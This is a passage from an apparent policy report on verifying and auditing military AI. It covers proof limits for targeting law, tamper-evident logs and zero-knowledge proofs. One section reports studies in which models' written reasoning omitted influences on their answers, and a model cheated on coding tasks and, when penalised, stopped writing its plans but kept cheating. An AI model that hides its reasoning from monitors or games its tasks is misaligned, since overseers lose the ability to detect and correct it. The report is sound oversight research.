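A proof can cover the control software, the equations of motion, and all winds and position errors within the stated limits, but it can't show that actual winds will stay within those limits or that $S$ is the right area. If a planner enters the latitude of one corner as 41.32 degrees instead of 41.31, that corner moves by 1.1 kilometres, and the proof will guarantee that the aircraft observes the wrong boundary.

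"Detect vehicles" also has a formula, but one of its terms comes from human opinion:

$$\Pr\big[f(x)=\text{vehicle}\;\big|\;y=\text{vehicle}\big]\ge 0.9.$$

Here $x$ is an image from the mission, $f(x)$ is the detector's answer, and $y$ is the correct label. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a vehicle, so in practice the labels people assign serve as the definition. A proof can cover the statistics, such as how large a trial must be, but it can't show that the labels are correct.

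Suppose labellers mark the vehicles in a set of images that contains 1,000, but miss 100 that are half hidden by trees. The detector finds 830 of the 900 labelled vehicles, so its measured detection rate is 92 percent. If it finds only 10 of the 100 hidden ones, its true detection rate is 84 percent, and the test wrongly counts those 10 detections as false alarms.

"Distinguish a combatant from a civilian" is harder to write as a mathematical property because the answer may not be in the image. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who looks the same all day loses that protection while he lays a mine at dawn and regains it afterwards.

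Suppose 30 of every 100 armed men near the border are shepherds guarding their flocks, and they look the same in images as the 70 fighters. Any rule based on the images treats all 100 alike, so it is wrong about either 30 of them or 70. More training can't fix this. Hours of observation or intercepted radio calls might, but somebody has to interpret them.

A proof could still show that the software never fires unless the classifier reports a combatant and a person has approved, but not that the classifier is right. The treaty also requires armed forces to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't give a probability at which doubt begins, so whoever writes the specification has to choose one.

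Proportionality adds a comparison between unlike things. The same treaty prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". (The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but accepts the principle.) An engineer might write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[H]\le k\,A,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[H]$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the military advantage and $k$ is the rate of exchange between them. The law provides no unit for $A$ and no value for $k$. A proof could show that a program adds up its estimates of harm correctly and never recommends an attack above a fixed cap. But a cap of five expected deaths would allow five deaths for a trivial target and forbid six to stop an attack that would kill a thousand.

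### Prohibitions and limits

The usual workaround is to replace an open-ended duty with narrower rules that a program can check. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that military procurement relies too heavily on stating what a system shall do. They want programmes to give equal weight to negative requirements, which state what a system shall not do under any conditions. Their examples of prohibited actions include entering restricted areas, attacking forbidden types of target, and continuing a mission with degraded sensors.

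In the thesis's design, a separate program called a sidecar blocks any forbidden action that the learned model proposes, as the patrol aircraft's safety layer does. Ideally a different contractor would write the sidecar, so that the company paid for mission performance can't loosen the limits. Each prohibition must trace back to a hazard, a legal constraint or an ethical concern, and engineers must test the model against every prohibition each time they retrain it. The thesis is about unmanned submarines, which often can't contact anyone, so the sidecar has to apply the rules of engagement and the law on its own.

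Rewriting a requirement as a prohibition works when the sidecar can measure what is prohibited, such as a position or a level of sensor signal quality. "Shall not attack civilians" still requires the same judgement as "protect civilians", and the sidecar would probably need a learned model to make it.

Fasano and Silva's evidence is a literature review and a walkthrough of an imaginary submarine programme. They didn't build a sidecar, and they acknowledge that the framework lacks empirical validation. They propose to verify the prohibitions mainly through simulated scenarios and deliberate faults, although a prohibition that applies "under any conditions" needs a proof.

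Limits on area, time and type of target are more modest substitutes. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or request further human input.

| Limit | Concern it addresses | What a program can check | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Civilians near the target | The aim point lies inside a listed zone | People who moved in after the survey |
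| Time | A decision that has gone stale | No more than 20 minutes have passed since approval | Changes within those 20 minutes |
| Target type | Attacks on civilian objects | The signal matches a listed military radar | Decoys, or a real radar beside a school |

Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit from a legal concern. If observers see nobody within 2 kilometres of an aim point, anyone walking there at 5 kilometres an hour would need at least 24 minutes. That justifies the 20-minute limit as long as people walk, but a car at 60 kilometres an hour would arrive in two minutes. The argument also fails if the observers missed someone closer, such as a family in a cellar.

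### A bounded domain for cyber defence

An operating domain can combine several of these limits. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, take the idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in declared conditions. They apply it to AI agents that defend civilian computer networks. The domain is a set of permitted combinations:

$$\text{ODD}\subseteq \mathcal A\times\mathcal T\times\mathcal D\times\mathcal P,$$

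where $\mathcal A$ lists kinds of asset, $\mathcal T$ periods of time, $\mathcal D$ levels of data sensitivity and $\mathcal P$ defensive actions. An agent might have permission to isolate a test machine during supervised hours but not to revoke every login in the company. With five kinds of asset, three kinds of period, four levels of sensitivity and seven actions, there are 420 combinations. People can review a list of that length, and a program can check any proposed action against it exactly. A further rule can admit exceptions, for instance when there are strong signs of ransomware.

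Kang and colleagues audit two invented incidents. In the first, an agent detects mass renaming of files on a critical server. It mistakes this approved migration for ransomware and disconnects the server, and customers lose a service. The agent's records, the human override and the recovery plan pass the audit, but the action falls outside the domain because nobody had entered the migration. In the second, clocks drift during maintenance and many one-time passwords fail. The agent mistakes this for an attack and locks out the whole organisation, and supervisors hear of it only afterwards. This incident fails the audit on both the domain and human control.

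The proposal also includes a score for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

$$L=\alpha\,[\text{outside the domain}]+\beta\,(1-P)+\gamma\,[\text{due-care conditions broken}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and $P$ is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the organisation met the due-care conditions. An action outside the domain then scores 1 if a qualified person could certainly have overridden it in time and 2 if nobody could. The weights are a policy choice. The score is a guide for investigators, not a calculation of damages.

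The evidence for SecODD consists of these two scenarios. Their pass and fail results follow from the assumptions in each scenario, not from measurements at a working security centre. A computer network is also a favourable setting, because its owner can keep an inventory of every machine. The patrol aircraft could similarly check its position and the time against a list, but there is no inventory of which lorries belong to smugglers.

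### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal known as guaranteed safe AI would go much further than lists of limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. One form of the guarantee is

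$$\Pr_M\big[\text{the system violates }\varphi\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for every } M\in\mathcal M,$$

where $\varphi$ is the specification, $\delta$ is the tolerated probability and $\mathcal M$ is a set of world models. Using a set allows for uncertainty about the world. If engineers add stronger winds to $\mathcal M$, reality is more likely to be covered, but the proof becomes harder.

The patrol aircraft's containment claim already has this structure. The world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on wind and position error, the specification is that the aircraft stays inside the permitted area, and the verifier is a program that checks the barrier condition.

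*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, explains why some proofs need a world model, which is a description of the system's environment. Engineers can define some properties from a network's inputs and outputs alone, such as whether small changes to an image alter its answer. But "no collision" concerns what happens in the sky, so proving it requires a world model. Human experts must audit this model, because every later guarantee depends on it.

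Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, who worked on technology security at the White House until 2025, want the defence sector to demand mathematical proofs. Their Defense One commentary, *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), compares testing to checking a chain link by link, which becomes less reliable as the chain grows. A proof can show that every link holds, however long the chain is. Their main evidence is a DARPA programme called HACMS, in which researchers proved properties of a quadcopter's flight software and expert hackers then failed to break in.

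That is impressive evidence about conventional software, but HACMS didn't prove that a learned model could recognise a target. Rajan and Ring also claim that a proof guarantees the intended behaviour even in conditions nobody has imagined. This claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, a proof begins with assumptions. In their example, China exploits an undiscovered flaw to corrupt the sensor data of an air defence system in the Taiwan Strait. A proof could rule out such a flaw in the software, but it wouldn't help if China transmitted false radar echoes, just as it didn't help when false satellite signals misled the patrol aircraft.

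### Objections to guaranteed safety

Critics go much further, arguing that a proof is about symbols and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory exhaustively checked the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain design errors but didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer's transistors would work.

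Critics also object that the necessary world models don't exist. Advocates have suggested proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would require predicting its effects on a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares asking for such proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A model of a town under attack would have similar gaps, because it would have to predict where frightened people will run.

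Even a perfect model needs measurements as inputs. A physicist may be able to predict how a blast will spread through a building, but the number of deaths depends on who is inside. If the army doesn't know, the people writing the proof can assume the worst, which rules out the attack, or rely on a guess.

Advocates reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that how much detail the model needs depends on the specification and the use. The containment proof, for instance, doesn't need a model of the people on the ground. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to verify, instead of trying to prove properties of whatever a manufacturer delivers.

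Another reply is that AI can help build the missing models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version together, and refine both as they operate. It cites earlier research in which agents learned world models with a measurable error. That would help with a vehicle whose handling changes with its load. But an error measurement made in ordinary traffic may not hold once an enemy changes tactics.

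In *Provably Safe AI*, also published by FAR.AI, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the most powerful AI systems should be illegal without at least a quantitative safety bound, much like untested drugs. He gives a small example of a successful proof. His team trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted the method it had learned as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This was possible because mathematicians agree on exactly what addition is, but there is no equally exact definition of "combatant" to check a network against.

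The objections are therefore stronger for some requirements than for others. Engineers can measure most of what a containment proof assumes and leave a margin for the rest. The critics are right for now about distinction and proportionality, because no one has a specification to prove, let alone a world model.

### Is specification now the main cost?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to build a "gatekeeper", in which AI would help people model a system's surroundings, search for proofs and train a controller that is easy to verify. ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in late 2025. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), commercial models had advanced so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to supply many of the necessary abilities anyway.

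In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, reports that the agency moved £18 million from machine learning to open tools for modelling and proof. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and physical systems will follow as the tools improve. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

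ARIA made this change for reasons other than agreement with its critics, but the work now focuses on software, where their case is weakest because software already consists of symbols. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe.

AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. A person or a language model can write the proof, and a small program called a trusted kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects any faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. Ammann argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, people will have to trust mainly the specifications and assumptions, so they must examine these carefully.

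Her thesis says that AI tools "stand to" make proof cheaper, but it doesn't show that they already have, and it gives no figures for the cost of a proof. One sign of progress it cites is a test of writing code rather than proving it correct, in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

The answer probably depends on the component. For conventional software such as the patrol aircraft's boundary guard, it may soon be harder to write the specification than to prove that the software meets it. For learned controllers, proof still takes a lot of work. Ammann hopes AI will find certificates that are much easier to check than to find, but checking can be hard too, as Preciado found with the two generators. For the law of armed conflict, the obstacle was always writing the specification,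 so making proofs easier changes little.

Ammann wants tools that help people audit a specification by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A weapon whose rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible situations to check, and a lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need about 85 hours. The lawyer might find that the rules forbid fire within 500 metres of a listed hospital but allow the weapon to fire on a lorry that is 600 metres from the hospital and carrying wounded people there.

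## What must an audit trail record, and how can a machine check it?

An audit trail must record enough for an investigator to work out which version of a system ran, what it received, what it produced and what people did next. A computer can check with little computation whether anyone has altered the record since an outsider last took a cryptographic fingerprint of it. But no computation on the record alone can show that its entries were true when the system wrote them.

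Suppose soldiers fire on a lorry because of a report from a patrol aircraft, then find a farmer's family inside. The manufacturer blames the ground station. The analyst remembers a warning on the screen, but the commander doesn't. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) raises the same problem for self-driving cars, asking whether a regulator could trace the steps that led to an accident. It recommends that standards bodies develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI.

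### What each field is for

For the patrol aircraft, a useful record needs at least nine fields:

| Field | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model and software | Which version ran? | Nobody knows whether last night's retrained detector was flying |
| Configuration | How had people set it up? | A higher reporting threshold hides lorries, and the weights look innocent |
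| Sensor inputs, or their hashes | What did it receive? | A bad detector looks the same as a dirty lens |
| Time and its source | When did it happen, and by which clock? | Nobody can tell whether approval came before the shot |
| Outputs with uncertainty | What did it report, and how sure was it? | A 51 percent guess looks like a 99 percent one |
| Safety-layer status | Did the guard act, and did its guarantee apply? | A lapse in the containment guarantee leaves no trace |
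| Data shown to the user | What could the person have known? | The analyst and the commander can't settle their dispute |
| User action | Who did what, and when? | Responsibility falls on whoever was on shift |
| Communications state | What could get through, and how late? | A delayed warning looks like an ignored one |

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing a single weight gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. So 32 bytes are enough to identify a network with millions of weights, as long as somebody keeps a copy of the network to compare.

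The log should record the source of each time because clocks can be wrong. An ordinary quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day, and the aircraft flies 86 metres in 1.7 seconds. A satellite clock is far more accurate, but an enemy who fakes the position signal can fake the time too. The log should therefore record the time from both clocks.

Misses are harder to record than false alarms. If the detector misses a lorry, it sends no report, so a log of reports won't mention it. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur. Under that definition, the log could include objects that scored just below the detector's reporting threshold. An investigator could then see whether the detector gave the lorry a score of 0.48 against a threshold of 0.50 or didn't register it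 at all.

The two fields about the user are easy to leave out because the model doesn't produce them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight.

### Development records

An operational log can show that a detector missed a motorcycle, but the cause may be decisions engineers made months earlier. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, therefore pairs the log of a model's outputs with records of how engineers built the model. These records include identifiers for each version of the training data, a record of experiments, and a run number from which engineers can reconstruct the whole process.

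The hash of the weights connects the two kinds of record. An investigator takes the hash from the entry for the missed motorcycle, finds the training run that produced those weights, and looks up its data. If the data contained 40 motorcycles among 60,000 vehicles, the investigator has a likely explanation. If the hash matches no approved run, somebody loaded a model that the authority never certified.

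The European draft describes traceability in similar terms. An authority or the provider should be able to verify from the logs that a running system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. They can do this only if they know what the approved version was.

Different parties usually keep the two records. The manufacturer holds the development records and has a reason to alter them after an accident. The authority can guard against this by keeping a hash of those records from the day it issues the certificate. If the manufacturer later removes an embarrassing test result, the records will no longer match the hash.

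### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain ties every entry to all the entries before it. It works as follows:

1. The system starts from an agreed value $c_0$.
2. It writes entry $e_1$, joins $c_0$ to the hash of that entry, and hashes the result to get $c_1$.
3. It does the same for every later entry:

$$c_i = H\big(c_{i-1}\,\|\,H(e_i)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings of bytes.

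If someone changes the third entry from "refused" to "approved", $c_3$ changes, and so does every value after it. An inspector who holds the old value of $c_{100}$ can recompute the chain and will get a different value.

But someone who controls the computer can recompute the chain too. They can change the third entry, calculate new values for the rest, and end up with a consistent log. The chain therefore protects only the entries that come before a checkpoint, a value that someone outside already holds.

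A digital signature shows who issued a checkpoint. The system signs $c_i$ with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without being able to forge one. This stops a stranger from inventing a log for the patrol aircraft, but whoever holds the secret key can still sign a false one.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are inefficient for checking a single entry. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, an inspector who wants to check the first entry against the final value needs the hashes of all the others, about 33.6 megabytes. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, requires much less data.

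Take a log of eight entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$. The system joins and hashes them in pairs, giving $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. It pairs those to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and pairs those to get a single value called the root. To prove that the sixth entry belongs to the log, it hands over the entry and three hashes: $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The inspector then computes

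$$h_6=H(e_6),\quad h_{56}=H(h_5\|h_6),\quad h_{5678}=H(h_{56}\|h_{78}),\quad \text{root}=H(h_{1234}\|h_{5678}),$$

and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. A forger who wanted a different sixth entry to pass would have to find another input that gives one of the same hashes.

A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof for a log of $1{,}048{,}576=2^{20}$ entries therefore takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the log doubles, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

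The designers must also mark entries and joined pairs of hashes differently before hashing them. Otherwise a forger could present the 64 bytes of a joined pair as an entry, and the proof would succeed.

Merkle trees can also show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged and that new entries were added only at the end. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose falsely issued website certificates, so the technique is well tested at a much larger scale than a patrol aircraft needs.

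### What a valid proof leaves open

The 640-byte proof shows that the log contained a particular entry when somebody computed the root, but the entry itself can be false. When an enemy's signals placed the patrol aircraft 500 metres inside its true position, the aircraft would have logged the false position, and the proof for that entry would still be valid.

The proof also can't show that the system logged everything, because the tree is consistent even if the software skipped an entry. Inspectors need evidence from outside the log to find the gap. For example, the camera's hardware can number every frame. At 30 frames a second, a one-hour flight should produce 108,000 numbers, so a log with 107,400 is missing 20 seconds of video. An artillery battery's own count of rounds fired can also expose a strike for which the ground station has no authorisation.

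A dishonest log-keeper can also maintain two logs, one for the inspector and one for the commander, each with valid signatures. The inspector and commander can detect this only by comparing their checkpoints or by having the system send every checkpoint to an independent body.

### The captured aircraft

Suppose the patrol aircraft takes off at 09:00 and writes ten entries a second. At 10:00 it sends its base a checkpoint that covers the first 36,000 entries. Jamming then cuts the link. At 10:40, after 60,000 entries, the aircraft comes down across the border and the neighbour's army takes it apart.

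The neighbour might want to publish a log in which the aircraft flew over one of its villages at 10:30. Nobody can change the first 36,000 entries without contradicting the checkpoint. If the log is a plain hash chain, the captors can rewrite the other 24,000 in under a second. If the aircraft also signed its entries with one fixed key, the captors must first extract the key from the wreck, but can then sign whatever they like.

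Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a better design in 1998. Each entry gets its own key, and each key is the hash of the one before it:

$$A_{i+1}=H(A_i),\qquad t_i=\mathrm{MAC}_{A_i}(c_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can compute without the key $A_i$. After making the tag, the aircraft computes the next key and erases the old one. The base keeps the first key, $A_1$, so it can recreate all the others and check every tag.

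The captors find only $A_{60{,}001}$. They would need an earlier key to alter an entry from 10:30, and calculating one would mean running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure.

| Protection | Entries 1 to 36,000 | Entries 36,001 to 60,000 | Later entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Changes detectable | Captors can forge | Captors can forge |
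| Chain with one signing key on board | Changes detectable | Captors can forge once they have the key | Captors can forge |
| Chain with forward-secure keys | Changes detectable | Captors can cut off the end but not alter the rest | Captors can forge |

The captors could still delete everything from entry 50,000 onwards and claim that the aircraft stopped recording at 10:23. Di Ma and Gene Tsudik proposed a remedy about a decade after Schneier and Kelsey. Their system merges each new tag into one running tag and erases the previous version. The captors can still destroy the whole log, but a shortened log fails the check because they can't recover the running tag as it stood at 10:23.

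The protection ends when the attacker gets in, which may be before the aircraft lands. If hackers take over the logging software at 10:15, they have every key from then on. The aircraft must also erase its old keys completely. Flash memory often keeps copies of old data, so the keys should be stored in a chip built to destroy them.

The base knows $A_1$, which is enough to compute all the tags, so the neighbour can object that the base could have forged the log itself. A neutral body could hold $A_1$ instead. The aircraft could also use forward-secure signatures, which outsiders can check with a public key without being able to forge them.

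### Replay

Investigators can learn more from a log if they can rerun the recorded version of the model on the recorded inputs. If the new outputs match the logged ones, investigators have good evidence that this model produced them. Rerunning the model on an image requires the image itself, because nobody can reconstruct it from a 32-byte hash. The hash only confirms that a stored image is the right one.

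Auditors should replay the flight controller one step at a time, giving it the recorded sensor readings at each step. If a simulator supplies the readings instead, a small difference in one command changes the aircraft's next position, which changes the next command, and the replay diverges from the real flight. If the detector carries information from one frame to the next, the log must also record that internal state, or the replay has to begin at the last restart.

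Identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Engineers can stop a language model from picking words at random by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most probable next word. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that outputs can vary even at this setting. The company gave the large open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

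All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

The researchers traced the differences to how busy the server was. Servers process requests in batches, and common software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. As in the flight controller, a different order can change the rounded sum slightly. When two words are nearly tied, that change can alter which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. When the researchers used software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

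The patrol aircraft's detector is easier to replay than a language model on a shared server, because it processes one camera's images on one processor. For the language model that summarises its reports, the authority should either require the slower software or accept a replay that only roughly matches. Rough matching works badly near a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the logged score is 0.5001 and the replay gives 0.4999, the original run reports a vehicle and the replay doesn't.

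### Storage, bandwidth and secrecy

Exact replay takes a lot of storage. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second fills about 670 gigabytes an hour. Compression might reduce that to 3.6 gigabytes, but it also changes the pixels, so the detector may produce different results when engineers replay the compressed video. One solution is to run the detector on compressed video in flight as well. The file then contains exactly the detector's input, though testers must also run their trials on compressed video.

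By comparison, storing a hash of every frame takes only about 3.5 megabytes an hour. A checkpoint with a root, a signature and a counter fits in about 100 bytes, so even a very weak radio link can carry one a minute. Checkpoints at that rate would have left the captors with about 600 entries after the last checkpoint instead of 24,000, if the link had held. But every transmission can help an enemy locate the aircraft, so a commander may prefer radio silence and a longer gap between checkpoints.

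CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, acknowledges that logging costs money and can slow a system down. It requires developers to explain limits on memory, storage and processing power, and to specify what happens if the log's memory overflows. For the patrol aircraft, a sensible rule would be to discard old video first and safety-layer entries last. Otherwise, an enemy could flood the camera with decoys and make the aircraft overwrite its most important entries.

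A captured log may reveal what the detector can and can't see. Schneier and Kelsey's design also encrypts each entry under a key derived from $A_i$, so the captors can't read entries from before the capture.

Hashes let an air force prove that an entry in a secret log is genuine without revealing the rest of the log. It can give an ally the root today, and next year disclose one entry with its 640 bytes of proof. The ally can then check that entry without seeing the other million. However, a hash hides only what an outsider can't guess. If an entry contains a position within a 10-kilometre square, accurate to 10 metres, there are only a million possibilities. A laptop can hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. The system must therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only along with the entry.

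### Proving which model ran

A log can contain the hash of the approved detector even if a different one was running. Replay can expose this, but the inspector needs a copy of the weights, which the manufacturer or the air force may refuse to hand over. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways to check which detector ran without giving the inspector the weights.

Trusted hardware relies on a chip with a secret key from its manufacturer. As software loads, the chip hashes it and signs a statement of what loaded. If that software is the approved detector and signs its own outputs, the inspector can trace each output to the approved version. In a 2024 benchmark, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running language models in this protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical requests by less than 7 percent.

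The inspector has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. Researchers used it to recover signing keys from fully updated Intel server chips, and an attacker with such keys can produce false statements that look genuine. The attack requires opening the machine, which captors would do.

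A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. The manufacturer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights with a random number added. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, it then proves that it knows weights $\theta$ that match the commitment and satisfy

$$f_\theta(x)=y,$$

without revealing anything else about the weights. Even a manufacturer who controls the whole computer can't prove a false result, unless the proof system or its software has a flaw.

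These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 the zkLLM paper reported that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes. In 2025 the zkPyTorch paper reported 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, an old image classifier. At that rate, a detector that processes ten images a second would need 22 hours of proving for each hour of flight. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the aircraft usually has to run a whole-number version of the network.

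Sampling keeps the proving time manageable. If the aircraft has already committed to all its inputs and outputs, the inspector can pick 300 images at random after landing, and proving those takes 11 minutes. If the software had used the wrong model on 1 percent of images, the chance that all 300 would match would be about 1 in 20.

| Method | What it proves | What the inspector must trust | Cost |
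|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | This model gives this output for this input | The stored copies | A second run, and access to the weights |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip loaded this software | The chip's maker, and everyone who could open the machine | Under 7 percent for most requests in the 2024 benchmark |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights matching the commitment give this output | The mathematics and the proof software | Seconds per image to minutes per run in the 2024 and 2025 figures |

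None of these methods shows that the image came from the camera, so a proof can be perfect even if the right detector was given a fake picture. Within one air force, replay is usually the best choice because inspectors can get clearance to see the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense between governments that won't share their weights.

### Does a model's written reasoning explain its actions?

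Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is another output of the model and may leave out what influenced the answer. Suppose the model that summarises the detector's reports recommends intercepting a lorry, and its written reasoning mentions that the lorry was driving without lights. An investigator could not conclude from this text alone that the lack of lights led to the recommendation.

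In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a note that appeared to give away the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can look complete and still omit a decisive influence.

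Written reasoning can still be valuable evidence. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught the cheating much more often when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the first model often wrote out its plan to cheat. When the researchers then penalised the model in training for writing such plans, it largely stopped writing them but continued to cheat.

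Investigators should therefore take it seriously if the reasoning states a plan to mislead the analyst, but they learn much less if it contains nothing suspicious, especially when the developer trained the model to write acceptable reasoning. The development records should show whether the model was trained this way. The log should also hold the original reasoning, because the summaries that OpenAI and others have given customers are one step further from whatever caused the decision.

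Investigators can test a stated reason by replay. They change the detector's report to say that the lorry had its lights on and run the model again 100 times. If it recommends interception just as often, the lack of lights probably wasn't necessary to the decision. It may still have contributed, since the model could have had a second sufficient reason, such as the lorry's route.

### What Article 12 requires

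The best-known legal duty to keep AI logs comes from Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't bind purely military systems but could serve as a model for defence contracts. Vendors of logging products disagree about what the article requires. Containment AI's *EU AI Act Art. 12* (2026) claims that businesses must prove that nobody altered their logs. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) says that Article 12 contains nothing about protecting records from tampering.

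FireTail is right about the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring a product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the inputs that led to a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or protection from alteration.

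The article requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and leaves the method open. There is still a good reason to make logs tamper-evident, since a log that anyone can rewrite arguably provides no traceability. The company's deadline of 2 August 2026 is out of date. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

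The draft international standard goes a little further than the law. Under its general requirements, an organisation must identify what it needs to protect the integrity of its logs. The draft recommends that entries preserve the integrity of their data over time, and it mentions checks for tampering only as a possibility. A company could apparently satisfy these clauses with passwords and backups. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the draft's storage rules, which cover secure backups and who may read, write or delete logs. Such controls keep outsiders away from a log, but they don't reveal changes by an administrator who has permission to make them.

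The European draft is stricter about how long providers must keep logs. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act set a minimum of six months, as Containment AI correctly notes. Under the draft, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. In the case of the family in the lorry, that could take years.

Neither standard is finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of late 2026 for the standards that support the Act, but the listings for these two drafts give publication dates in May and June 2027. Following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance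 only after the European Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. An air force that wants tamper-evident logs before then will have to require them in its own contracts.

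## Can the records show that a person exercised judgement?

Records can show that a named person approved a strike, and sometimes that the person had no time to think about it. They can't prove that the person exercised judgement, because a careful approval and a careless one can leave the same entry in the log.

Suppose the patrol aircraft's ground station logs that Captain Marini approved an interception at 10:42:17. Even an unaltered log wouldn't show whether she studied the video for five minutes or pressed the button while talking on the radio. Showing that she met a standard like Directive 3000.09's "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require separate evidence that she understood the report, knew how it could be wrong, had time to check it, and was free to refuse.

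### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and the buttons the crew pressed at their consoles. Investigators could therefore compare the crew's reports with the data on the crew's screens.

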